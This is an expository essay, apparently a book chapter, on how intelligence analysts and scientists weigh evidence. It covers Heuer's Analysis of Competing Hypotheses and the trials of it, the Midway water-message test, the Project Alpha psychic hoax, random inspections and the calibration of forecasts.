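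For years, police in Germany, Austria and France found the same unknown woman's DNA at crime scenes, about 40 in all, including the scene of a policewoman's murder in Heilbronn. In 2009 they discovered that the DNA belonged to a worker who had handled the cotton swabs before the police bought them. Each new match had made it seem more likely that the woman had been at the crime scenes, but more matches would never have exposed the error, because the contaminated swabs were producing them.

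Agreeing results corroborate each other more strongly when they come from different methods. In the early twentieth century the French physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. They relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. All gave roughly the same number, though they shared few assumptions that could have caused the same error in all of them, and most of the remaining sceptics accepted that atoms exist.

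Scientists can also trace a fault shared by several reports more easily than intelligence analysts can, because scientists publish their methods and usually name the suppliers of their materials. Intelligence services conceal their sources, sometimes even from each other, which makes it harder for their own analysts to notice that two reports came from the same source. The commission on Iraq found in 2005 that American agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources a finished paper relied on. After the CIA gave up on Curveball, the agency took more than a month to find and withdraw every report based on what he had told the Germans.

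## Comparing rival explanations

Jones's informants on Mont Pinçon gave him three explanations of what the Germans were building there, all wrong, and he had to think of a fourth himself. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture that *Science* printed in 1890, the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin argued that people usually settle on an explanation too early. A scientist who thinks of one grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child. He dwells on the facts that fit and neglects the rest, while still believing that he has an open mind. By then the explanation has become what Chamberlin called a ruling theory.

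Scientists of the time recommended using a "working hypothesis" to look for facts, without defending it for its own sake. Chamberlin thought this was better than a ruling theory, but saw how easily a working hypothesis becomes one. He proposed that scientists think of every reasonable explanation at the start and investigate them all, so that they don't become attached to any one of them.

Chamberlin's example was the origin of the Great Lakes. Some geologists thought the lakes were old river valleys with blocked outlets, some thought glaciers had dug them, and others thought the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin believed that all three were partly right and that the problem was to find out how much each had contributed. A geologist who began with only one of these ideas would have found good evidence for it and stopped. He admitted that his method was hard to teach, because students would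 rather hear a single explanation, such as that glaciers dug the lakes.

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt revived interest in Chamberlin by urging scientists to think of several hypotheses and devise an experiment that would rule out at least one. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects the method with a debate in statistics over whether to test a single "null" hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, or to compare several models using the same data. An intelligence analyst cannot run experiments and has to compare explanations using the evidence on file.

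### Heuer's eight steps

The CIA's Richards Heuer, who later studied the Nosenko affair, designed a procedure for this. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he had written for the agency between 1978 and 1986, observed that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, but much of it would support other answers just as well. Few people can keep five explanations in mind and judge every report against each of them, so Heuer had analysts draw a table. His Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has eight steps:

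1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently. Keep any that nothing contradicts, even if nothing supports them. Deception often belongs here, because a good deception leaves few signs.
2. List the evidence, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but have not seen.
3. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
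4. Reword, merge or add explanations where necessary. Move evidence that fits all of them equally well to a separate list. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but not which illness he has.
5. Go down each column looking for evidence against that explanation. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that decide the result, and consider what would follow if they were mistaken or planted.
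7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
8. Say in advance what future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer called ACH "proven", though he cited no trial of it. He was more careful about the table, describing the number of minuses as only a rough guide because some evidence matters more than the rest. He told analysts who disagreed with the table to add whatever they had left out. He also suggested that they could replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of each item if each explanation were true, which Bayes' rule requires.

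### The ray that stopped car engines

The stories of a German ray that stopped car engines make a good exercise because Jones eventually learned that sentries had stopped the cars for television signal surveys. Until then, the obvious explanations were a real ray or a pure rumour. In the table below, a plus marks evidence that is consistent with the explanation, and a minus marks evidence that is not. The figures, which are invented, give the probability of each item of evidence if the explanation were true.

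| Evidence | Real ray | Pure rumour | Cars ordered to stop for surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many travellers tell detailed stories of stopped engines in Germany | + 0.5 | + 0.5 | + 0.5 |
| Similar stories spread in England after the British plant a rumour | + 0.8 | + 0.8 | + 0.8 |
| The engine fails before the sentry appears | + 0.9 | + 0.9 | − 0.1 |
| The sentry says tests are in progress, and later lets the car go | + 0.6 | + 0.3 | + 0.9 |
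| The stories cluster around two mountains, the Brocken and the Feldberg | + 0.5 | − 0.1 | + 0.5 |
| Those mountains are the sites of the first two German television towers | − 0.01 | − 0.01 | + 0.9 |
| **Number of minuses** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Relative likelihood, from multiplying each column** | 10 | 1 | 150 |

The English stories would have spread whether or not Germany had a ray, so they do not directly help an analyst choose between the columns, and step 4 would remove them. But they affect how strongly the German stories support a real ray. Before the British planted their rumour, an analyst might have given a rumour only a 10 per cent chance of producing so many detailed accounts, and a real ray a 50 per cent chance. The German stories would then have favoured the ray by 5 to 1. The English stories showed that a rumour could easily produce as many accounts, which brings that ratio down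 to 1. An analyst should therefore use the English stories to correct the first row before removing them.

Now suppose the analyst has thought only of the ray and the rumour, and does not know about the television towers. The ray has no minuses and the rumour has one, because we would expect a rumour to spread wherever British tourists went. Counting minuses therefore favours the ray. So does multiplying the likelihood ratios of 2 for the sentries and 5 for the clustering, which gives 10 to 1. But someone who initially thought a rumour 50 times as likely as a ray would still favour the rumour by 5 to 1. ACH ignores how plausible each explanation was beforehand, and the National Research Council criticised it for this. In this case, those starting odds would have kept the analyst from believing in the ray, but not from believing in a pure rumour, which was also wrong.

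With the towers and the third explanation added, the ray and the survey have one minus each, so they tie on a count of minuses. But the survey's minus requires only that drivers, or people who repeated their stories, put two events in the wrong order, whereas the ray's requires a 1 in 100 coincidence. Multiplying the probabilities takes this difference into account, and the evidence favours the survey over the ray by 15 to 1. If the analyst had begun with odds of 1 to 50 to 5 for the ray, the rumour and the survey, they would become 10 to 50 to 750, making the survey about 93 per cent likely.

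The coincidence of the towers is by far the most diagnostic item, so step 6 requires another look at it. Perhaps the engineers who built television transmitters would also have worked on a ray and tested it at the same sites. If a real ray gave a 1 in 5 chance of finding the towers there, instead of 1 in 100, the evidence would slightly favour the ray over the survey. The survey would still be 75 per cent likely, but only because it started with better odds. A column of pluses and minuses would look the same for 1 in 100 and 1 in 5 unless the analyst decided that 1 in 5 deserved a plus.

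Multiplying does not guard against circular reporting, and ACH can encourage it because an analyst who marks each item separately may not notice that two items have the same origin.

### The explanation missing from the list

Counting or multiplying could not have added the survey to the list of explanations. Jones learned of it from a refugee. Analysts made the same kind of mistake about the flying bomb's engine when nobody considered that a catapult could launch the bomb.

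Heuer cited research by the psychologist Charles Gettys to warn that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. They are also poor at noticing what is missing. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a chart of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full chart put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a chart that left out several major causes, which should have raised that figure to about 47 per cent, but it rose to only 14 per cent.

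An analyst can add a column for "something else" but cannot fill it in, because nobody knows how probable the evidence would be under an explanation that nobody has described. The column can still remind the analyst that the list of explanations may be incomplete. The list is probably incomplete when every explanation on it requires a remarkable coincidence, as both the ray and the rumour do to account for the position of the television towers.

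Chamberlin thought that having several hypotheses also helps investigators find new evidence, because each one suggests a different line of inquiry. An analyst who took the rumour seriously would have wondered why it concerned only the Brocken and the Feldberg, and one who took the ray seriously would have wanted to know what equipment was on those mountains. Both would have had reason to find out what the Germans were doing there.

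Heuer claimed that ACH would have helped analysts in 1998, when India tested nuclear weapons after American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. He thought that analysts using ACH would certainly have listed the possibility that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. They would then have had to consider whether they could expect to see any evidence of it. This is good advice, but Heuer gave it after the test, when everyone knew that this possibility belonged on the list.

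### Trials of the method

Robert Folker, an American air force sergeant, ran the earliest trial in 2000, a small experiment with military analysts that compared a structured method with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) describes the method as ACH and says that Folker found it offered a significant advantage.

Later trials were less favourable. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They gave 24 people evidence in stages, so that an explanation that looked weak at first gained support later. ACH reduced the bias in people with no experience of analysis, but not in those with experience, who were less biased to begin with. ACH did not make people more willing to change their minds. In 2019 Martha Whitesmith reported that ACH reduced neither confirmation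 bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested 50 British analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They picked half at random for a half-day course in ACH and had them use it. The other half used whatever method they liked. Everyone had to work out which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to, using 12 clues such as his language. The analysts knew how common each clue was in each tribe, and what share of the population each tribe made up:

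| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability after the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The clues raised the probabilities of Acanda and Conda, both by a factor of about 1.5, so an analyst needed the population figures to see that Conda was much more likely. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took those figures into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Nine of the 25 using ACH chose the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. A random guess would have been right a quarter of the time.

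The trial had so few people that it could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. It gives better evidence about how analysts use ACH. Those trained in it were more likely to consider which clues were diagnostic (20 to 8) and to check how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions (15 to 1). But only five of them followed the rule of judging by contrary evidence alone, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. In the other group, the researchers could check the reasoning of 16 analysts, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched their reasoning.

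Some official guidance also changes the method. Dhami and colleagues point out that a British defence intelligence manual tells analysts to estimate how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, score that likelihood from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. Estimating the likelihood is right, but adding the scores is the wrong way to combine them. An explanation that makes one item almost impossible loses at most four points, and can recover them from several items that fit every explanation fairly well.

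Analysts in the same experiment also estimated how likely each tribe was. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that the ACH group's estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who did not use ACH. They also broke the rules of probability more often, for instance by adding up to more than 100 per cent. Correcting such errors afterwards and averaging several analysts' estimates improved accuracy.

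Two of the same researchers later tested ACH with evidence more like what analysts use, in reports that varied in source reliability and information credibility. Their 227 participants judged two hypotheses in each of six cases. The judgments of people who used ACH were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique, and both groups changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required.

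Maegherman and colleagues tested ACH on decisions about criminal guilt in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021). They expected people to favour evidence of guilt, but participants preferred evidence that would clear the suspect, whether or not they used ACH. The study therefore could not show whether ACH corrects a bias towards guilt. Participants also failed to apply the method properly.

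In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let 15 AI language models choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH. The changes in the models' ratings for generating hypotheses ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60. Some models generated several good explanations but left most of them out of their final answers. The results do not separate the effect of ACH from that of the other techniques.

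### What defenders can answer

Heuer thought ACH would improve the odds of reaching the right answer, though he never promised that it would produce one. He also thought it would leave a record of how an analyst had reached a judgement and show colleagues exactly where they disagreed. Analysts may therefore find it useful even if it does not make them more accurate. For instance, a supervisor who learns that a conclusion depends on one informant can have someone check that informant.

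This defence is weaker if the table does not record how the analyst reasoned. Nine of the 25 trained British analysts reached conclusions that their own tables did not support. Heuer told analysts to revise the table when they disagreed with it, but if an analyst keeps revising until the table supports his conclusion, it does not show how he reached that conclusion.

Defenders can also object that the tribe problem left out the hardest parts of intelligence work. The analysts received all four hypotheses and knew that the captive had taken a truth serum, so they did not have to think of a missing explanation or suspect a lie. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, and see no reason why ACH should help with those when it does not help with an easy one. This is a good answer for the parts of ACH that weigh evidence but a poor one for the first step, listing hypotheses, because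 the experiment supplied them all and so could not test whether ACH helps people think of more.

The evidence about groups is also thin. Gregorio Convertino and colleagues studied nine groups of three students in 2008 and found that confirmation bias persisted but was weaker in groups whose members began with different beliefs. This fits Heuer's advice to bring together people who think differently. But all nine groups used a version of ACH, so the study cannot show whether ACH helped or hurt them.

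### Niemoczynski and the best explanation

Niemoczynski objects to the whole basis of ACH. He accuses Heuer of "psychologism", by which he means treating analysis as a matter of avoiding mental mistakes. He argues that an analyst is supposed to produce knowledge, and that whether evidence supports a conclusion depends on logic, not on the analyst's psychology. He makes the same complaint about Randolph Pherson, Heuer's later co-author, who thought that CIA analysts no longer needed to know the difference between kinds of inference.

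Niemoczynski considers inference to the best explanation the most important kind of inference. He calls it abduction, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Someone who walks into a room and sees white beans on one table and a bag of white beans on another will suppose that the loose beans came from the bag. A burglar might have brought them from somewhere else, but the bag is a better explanation. Niemoczynski argues that ACH instead misuses Popper's idea of refutation, because an explanation that no evidence has contradicted may simply not have been tested in the right way.

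His alternative, the Abductive Hypothesis Matrix, is also a table. The analyst rates how well each explanation fits each item of evidence, from 1 to 5, adds up the ratings and chooses the explanation with the highest total. In an invented case about India, instruments have detected tremors that might be from nuclear tests or earthquakes, but they have detected no radioactive material. There is new construction at the test sites, informants report secret operations, the region has had earthquakes before, and geologists cannot tell what caused the tremors. On Niemoczynski's ratings, a concealed test has the highest total, with 20 points, ahead of natural earthquakes with 15 and no testing with 11. On his version of ACH, natural earthquakes are the best explanation because they have the fewest minuses, two against three for each of the others.

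The example shows that the methods can disagree, but not which is better, because the case is invented and its only right answer is the one its author prefers. Niemoczynski is right that pluses and minuses are too crude for ambiguous tremors, and that tremors are stronger evidence when there is new construction at a test site. But Heuer had already allowed for probabilities instead of pluses and minuses, and had used India as an example when warning against treating missing evidence as a refutation.

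Adding up ratings for fit also brings back a problem Heuer was trying to avoid, that a long list of evidence can fit almost any explanation. In the Indian case, the tremors and the geologists' uncertainty about them are the same evidence described twice, but both add points. The explanation that the test was concealed also gains points from the lack of radioactive material, much as a perfectly hidden weapons plant fits an empty search.

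A more basic fault in the list of explanations is that two of them overlap. If the tremors were earthquakes and not nuclear tests, then on this evidence India was not testing, so "natural earthquakes" is one way for "no testing" to be true. It cannot be more probable than "no testing", yet it ranks higher in both tables. A detailed explanation can fit the evidence better than a general one and still be less likely, because it requires more things to be true.

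Logic can reveal such faults, but not whether analysts make fewer mistakes with one table than with another. Niemoczynski says that ACH has had only one proper academic trial, overlooking several of the experiments above. He reports no trial of his own method, though he suggests that future research should test it on real decisions.

Both tables would work poorly for Chamberlin's example of the Great Lakes. If river valleys, glaciers and a sagging crust each had a column, evidence for one would seem to count against the others, although all three had helped to form the lakes. A geologist would need a column for every combination of causes to make the explanations mutually exclusive. Three possible causes would require eight columns, including one for none of them, and even those would not show how much each cause had contributed.

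## Collecting evidence from a subject that can respond

Analysts who compare explanations usually have to work with the evidence on file. Collectors can sometimes create new evidence, as an experimenter does, by doing something to the opponent and watching what happens. But an opponent who notices the experiment can choose its result.

### A false message about water

In May 1942 American codebreakers could read enough Japanese naval messages to know that a large attack was coming at a place the Japanese called AF. Codebreakers in the Philippines, Hawaii and Melbourne had all identified AF as Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific. Sarah Pruitt writes for the History Channel that a Japanese aircraft reporting on the weather near Midway in March had also mentioned AF. But some officers in Washington thought AF might be Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. According to the NSA, the American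 signals intelligence agency, Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, could not commit his limited forces on a hunch.

Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* describes how the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor tested whether AF was Midway. One of them, Jasper Holmes, knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii, and knew that an undersea cable still linked the atoll to Hawaii. He proposed using the cable to tell Midway's commander to send an uncoded radio report that the atoll's freshwater plant had broken down. Japanese listeners, probably on Wake Island, would pick up the message and pass the news to Tokyo. If AF was Midway, the Americans could then expect to intercept a Japanese signal saying AF was short of water.

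On 22 May the Melbourne station reported such a signal, in which naval intelligence in Tokyo quoted the "AF air unit" as saying it had only enough water for two weeks. According to the Department of Defense's *Battle Midway*, Nimitz then began planning to place his carriers north-east of Midway, where they could ambush the Japanese fleet.

The test was good because the shortage was invented. Suppose the Americans had a 40 per cent chance of intercepting and reading a Japanese report of it. If AF was Midway, that was also their chance of seeing AF linked with a water shortage. If AF was Samoa, they would have seen this only if Samoa had also run short of water that week and they had intercepted a report of it, which might have had a 1 in 1,000 chance. The signal was therefore about 400 times as likely if AF was Midway. A report linking the shortage to a different code name would have been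 equally strong evidence that AF was not Midway. Intercepting no report would have been equally likely either way, so it would have left the odds unchanged.

All this depended on the Japanese not knowing about the test. If they had seen through it, they could have reported a shortage at AF to draw the American fleet to the wrong place. Even a 5 per cent chance of this would have cut the ratio from 400 to about 8, so the instructions went by cable, which the Japanese could not intercept. The Melbourne codebreakers apparently did not know about the test either. They asked Hawaii to check whether Midway had really sent the message, and said that if it had, that would confirm AF was Midway. What Hawaii hoped to find therefore cannot have influenced their reading of the signal.

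### Three weeks of red lights

The German bomber crews who thought that British observers were signalling to fighters with red lights also had a hypothesis and a predicted signal. They spent three weeks looking for red lights beneath them and found some, but they had no count of the red lights showing where no bomber was overhead.

Suppose the crews saw a red light on 30 of every 100 stretches of ground they crossed. If they had also watched similar stretches well away from any bomber and seen lights just as often, they would have learned that the lights had nothing to do with them. Without that comparison, the 30 sightings look like confirmations of the theory. Some crews could also have been asked to record every light they saw, of any colour, without being told the theory. The Americans at Midway needed no separate control group because nobody would have reported their invented shortage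 by coincidence.

Jones came across the missing kind of comparison by accident. British bomber crews repeatedly reported that single-engined German night fighters with yellow lights in their noses were following them, although the Germans had no single-engined fighters flying at night then. When Jones eventually asked a German night-fighter crew, they said they had seen much the same thing. Evidently the lights were not seen only by British crews, though nobody fully explained them.

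Even a properly controlled result may not last if the subject is an opponent. A farmer can use an experiment on wheat to help predict next year's crop, but an opponent may learn from an experiment what to change. Jones pointed out that if British radar identification sets had ever upset German searchlights, as some pilots believed, the Germans would have corrected the fault.

### Conjurors in the laboratory

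In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell gave Washington University in St Louis $500,000 to study psychic powers. The physicist Peter Phillips became director of the new laboratory and decided to look for people who could bend metal with their minds. Two of the applicants, Steve Shaw, 18, and Michael Edwards, 17, were magicians working secretly with James Randi, a well-known magician who exposed fake psychics. Randi called the hoax Project Alpha.

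Randi also wrote to Phillips to tell him how to catch cheats. *Project Alpha*, in the Skeptic's Dictionary, lists some of his advice. Phillips was to put only one object in front of a subject at a time, refuse to let subjects change the procedure, and be suspicious of odd demands. Randi offered to come and watch at his own expense, but Phillips replied that he could manage without him.

In the early sessions, the table was usually covered with spoons and keys, each with a paper label on a loop of string. The young men swapped the labels after the staff had measured the objects, so a spoon seemed to have changed shape when it was a different spoon. *Project Alpha* (Funnell, 2025) describes the same trick. The Washington Post explained others in an article attached to *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), a defence intelligence memorandum that the CIA later released.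 The staff gave Edwards pictures in stapled envelopes and left him alone to concentrate. He took out the staples, looked at the pictures and put the staples back. Once he lost a staple in the dark. He asked to feel the envelope again, named the picture and tore the envelope open before anyone could notice the missing staple, and the staff counted this as a success.

When the staff changed a test, the conjurors sometimes complained of "bad vibrations" and refused to do it. Allowing such refusals is a serious fault in an experiment, because it lets the subject choose which results go into the record. A conjuror who can cheat in six tests out of ten and declines the other four will appear to have succeeded six times out of six. Counting each refusal as a failure would remove most of the advantage.

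In *The Project Alpha Papers*, Phillips (2015) gives the researchers' side. He regarded the first two years as exploratory and wanted to give the young men freedom to show what they could do. In August 1981 he showed a videotape of the sessions to a convention of parapsychologists, said he was not claiming the effects were genuine, and asked for advice. By then he had consulted Randi, and he added words such as "apparently" to his written report. The laboratory then imposed strict controls under a new principal researcher, Michael Thalbourne. The effects disappeared, and the laboratory stopped working with the two men in 1982, before Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983.

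Krippner (2016), in a review of *The Project Alpha Papers*, adds that Randi himself once wrote in favour of starting with loose controls and gradually tightening them. This is reasonable when the subject is not trying to deceive anyone, because strict conditions might hide a weak effect before the researchers know what to look for. But loose controls favour a conjuror over an honest applicant, so a laboratory that keeps whoever does best in the loose sessions will tend to select the people who are best at cheating.

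Phillips had also received a direct warning. Krippner reports that the young men climbed into the laboratory through a window one night and arranged some effects for the staff to find in the morning. Phillips guessed what had happened and told a colleague that a couple of "young rascals" had fooled him. He said nothing to his staff because he could not see why the two men would want to play tricks. Motive was a poor guide, as it was with the defector Yuri Nosenko, and Phillips had not thought of the men's real motive.

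The science writer Martin Gardner thought the laboratory should have used hidden cameras. Phillips answered that the university committee that protected research subjects would have objected. That may be true, but most of Randi's precautions required no secrecy. Permanent marks on the spoons would have defeated the label trick even if the conjurors had known about them.

Phillips was the kind of dupe Wiener had in mind, though never completely convinced. He told the Post that at one point he was 80 per cent sure the powers were real. He never published a definite claim, and his later experiments gave the right answer.

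Randi had called Project Alpha an experiment, and the sociologist Marcello Truzzi (1987), in *Zetetic Scholar*, asked whether it was a good one. Truzzi thought it showed that some researchers were gullible but said little about parapsychologists in general. Most of those who saw the videotape in 1981 were hostile to it, and Truzzi says that Randi, sitting next to him, told him he was proud of them. Randi had also announced a "Project Beta" without saying what result would count as success. Months later he declared it a success because parapsychologists had asked conjurors for help. Truzzi suspected, but could not prove, that Randi had changed the project after the original plan failed.

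Truzzi compared Project Alpha with an older hoax. In the 1880s the psychical researcher Richard Hodgson invited people to séances and asked them to write down what they had seen. His colleague S. J. Davey secretly performed conjuring tricks at these séances. Many witnesses described things that Davey had not done, or described his tricks in a way that ruled out the method he had used. Since Hodgson knew what had happened, he could measure how unreliable such accounts were. The séances served as a control for the accounts the same witnesses had given of other mediums.

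A laboratory or an intelligence service can test its own safeguards by hiring someone to try to cheat it. If a hired conjuror succeeds in eight sessions out of ten, a success under those conditions is weak evidence of psychic power. If he fails every time, the researchers have learned only that this conjuror could not fool them. Randi himself fell for a false report despite his expertise. A critic sent Shaw and Edwards a fake newsletter announcing a $217,000 fund for psychic research, and Randi publicly mocked a company for providing the money, although the newsletter had not named a donor.

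### Inspections that nobody can predict

Inspectors looking for banned weapons also deal with people who know what tests to expect. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites, and the inspectors have time to visit 100 of them each month. They could work through the list in order and see every site in ten months. Or they could choose 100 sites at random each month, and sometimes visit the same site twice.

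If there is one illegal workshop, and the inspectors always recognise it when they see it, these are their chances of finding it within ten months:

| Method | The workshop cannot move | The owner can move it between visits |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed order that the owner knows | 100% | 0% |
| A new random tenth each month | 65% | 65% |

The fixed order is better for finding something that does not respond, such as a cracked pipe, because it avoids repeat visits. But an owner who knows the order can move the workshop to a site the inspectors have just left. If the inspectors draw lots instead, moving the workshop does not help, because every site has a 10 per cent chance of a visit each month, including the one they visited last month. The chance of missing the workshop ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent.

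The agronomist in the wheat trial also drew lots, but she could publish the list of plots a month in advance because soil cannot respond to it. Inspectors have to keep the result of their draw secret until they reach the gate. Anyone who knows the orbits of American reconnaissance satellites can work out when they will pass over. To hide their preparations for nuclear tests in 1998, Indian engineers did much of their work at night and put equipment back in its usual place before morning.

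Random inspection is much better at finding a large programme than a small one. If 20 of the 1,000 sites break the rules, the probability that a month's visits will find at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If only one site breaks them, the probability is 10 per cent. A month of clean inspections is therefore good evidence against 20 illegal sites but very weak evidence against one. This gives someone planning to cheat a reason to put everything in one place, although doing so limits what he can build.

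The figures also assume that inspectors never overlook a violation. If they notice only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the chance of finding at least one of 20 falls from 88 to 64 per cent. Inspectors with a good tip should visit the suspected site first, but they should reserve some visits for sites drawn at random. If they go only where tips send them, an opponent can control where they go by planting false tips.

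### How much to tell a source

Collectors also have to decide how much to tell their own sources. A briefed source may colour his reports, and Jones also saw a danger that the enemy might learn from the source what the British already knew. But a source who does not know that an odd-looking aerial matters may ignore it, and Jones said that on vital occasions he had sources who worked better the more he told them about what he wanted and why.

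Some invented figures illustrate what a collector gains and loses by briefing an agent. Suppose an agent who has heard nothing about a new kind of radar will report it 20 per cent of the time if it is there, and 1 per cent of the time if it is not. After a full description, he will report it 80 per cent of the time if it is there, but also 20 per cent of the time if it is not, because he now mistakes other structures, such as water towers, for it. Briefing him makes him four times as likely to report a real radar, but cuts the likelihood ratio of his report from 20 to 4. It also makes his silence more informative. If he reports nothing after being briefed, the odds that the radar is there fall to a quarter of their previous value, compared with about four-fifths if he had not been briefed.

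It therefore makes sense to tell the agents searching for evidence about the theory, but to have someone who has not heard it check what they find. Jones's test for reports about the V-2 depended on informants not having heard the theory. If the British had told their agents to look out for liquid oxygen, people who knew nothing about the rocket would have mentioned it too, and the test would have failed.

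Experimenters call this kind of ignorance blinding, and drug trials use dummy pills to achieve it. Social psychologists often go further and mislead people about the purpose of a study. Relias Media's *Deceiving subjects* gives one researcher's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the articles in the field's leading journals involve some deception. Researchers defend the deception mainly as the only way to get honest responses.

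Blinding should hide the answer the investigator expects, but not how the data are produced. Charles Kittel's British colleague, who stayed ashore to avoid a small bias, never discovered that the minesweeper crews were guessing the distances. He could have learned how they made their estimates without knowing which pattern of mines anyone expected.

An agent is also in more danger than a patient. If he is arrested, he may reveal everything his service has asked him to find, whereas a patient who guesses which pill he is taking may spoil one result. A collector can reduce both risks by asking open questions, such as what is on the hill and how tall it is. He can also include some questions he can already answer, to check whether the agent is reporting what he sees.

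### Secrecy and publication

The Midway test would have been worthless if the Americans had published their method first. Publishing it soon afterwards would have been dangerous, because the Japanese could have changed their codes and cut off the codebreakers' best source. On 7 June 1942 the Chicago Tribune reported that the US Navy had known about the Japanese plan in advance, but the Japanese apparently did not notice.

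Too many observers can also disturb the work. Jones compared his search for the German V-weapons to finding a hare hidden in a field, and said he could not do it with a committee watching every step. He was spending so much time answering committees' questions that Churchill let him miss their meetings.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Phillips improved his methods soon after he showed his videotape to other researchers, who saw in one session faults that his staff had missed for nearly two years. Meanwhile, the American government had its own secret psychic programme, GRILL FLAME, which studied whether people could describe distant places they had never seen. The defence intelligence memorandum about Project Alpha argued that the scandal should not affect GRILL FLAME. It mentioned some real safeguards, including a government monitor at the sessions and a rule that nobody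 revealed the target until all the data had been recorded. But it also relied, as Phillips had, on trust in the subjects, whom it described as "known to have extremely high ethical standards". Outsiders could not test these assurances, and the work continued under various names until 1995.

Conjurors keep secrets for a similar reason, since a trick is worth less once everyone knows how it works. Truzzi accepted that Randi had a right to protect his methods, but said that Randi could not then claim to have proved scientifically that trickery explained every effect. A few people still believed that some of Shaw's metal-bending was genuine. Truzzi thought they were wrong, but he also thought that without a full account of the tricks, the rest of the public had to take Randi's word. Governments ask for the same kind of trust when they publish a conclusion and withhold the evidence.

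A service can reduce the need for trust by letting a qualified outsider see everything, as Jones did with H. P. Robertson, or by publishing after the danger has passed. Parker's work on Midway is an example of the second. He could not find the order to send the false message in Nimitz's message files or war diary, so he wrote in a 1993 official history that "no direct evidence exists" that the episode took place, although he reported the Japanese signal about the water shortage. A reader, Rear Admiral Donald Showers, wrote to correct him. Showers had been an ensign at Pearl Harbor in 1942 and was sitting at the next desk when Holmes suggested the idea.

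## How often intelligence judgments and scientific findings prove right

Parker learned of his mistake about Midway because someone who had been in the room wrote to him. Analysts rarely get such a correction, and most intelligence services don't track how often their judgments are right.

A single forecast is hard to score. If an analyst gives a coup a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, he may have been wrong or just unlucky. But if he makes 100 forecasts at 70 per cent, about 70 of the events should happen. This agreement between stated probabilities and results is called calibration. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who said "30 per cent" every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts wouldn't show which days were more likely to be wet. He also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than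 to those that don't.

The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had assigned each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

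The intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied were on the right side of 50 per cent 94 per cent of the time. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Always giving the overall frequency of the events as the forecast would have scored 0.240. The stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. Moving the forecasts further from 50 per cent, for instance from 75 to 90, reduced the gap to under 5 points, but Mandel and Barnes tested this correction on the same forecasts they had used to fit it.

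The analysts were most underconfident about difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes suspect this caution comes from having to defend every judgment to managers and sceptical readers.

Analysts who choose what to forecast can stick to easy questions. To check for this, experts sorted the forecasts by difficulty. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts had given the first a higher probability about 97 per cent of the time for easier forecasts and 91 per cent for harder ones. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later scored another 2,013 forecasts, which analysts had expressed in words. They again found good accuracy and underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics were the main reason for these results.

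A more serious limitation is that the 1,514 forecasts were only 39 per cent of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. Some of the others were too vague to score or depended on conditions. A quarter were explanations of past or current events, which nobody scored.

### Other agencies

Miller (2021) scored 199 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent were correct. Some of these judgments concerned what governments already intended, so the study is a rare measure of how often claims about secrets are correct. The result depends on historians having since found out the truth, and using a different historical list of nuclear programmes lowers it to 75 per cent.

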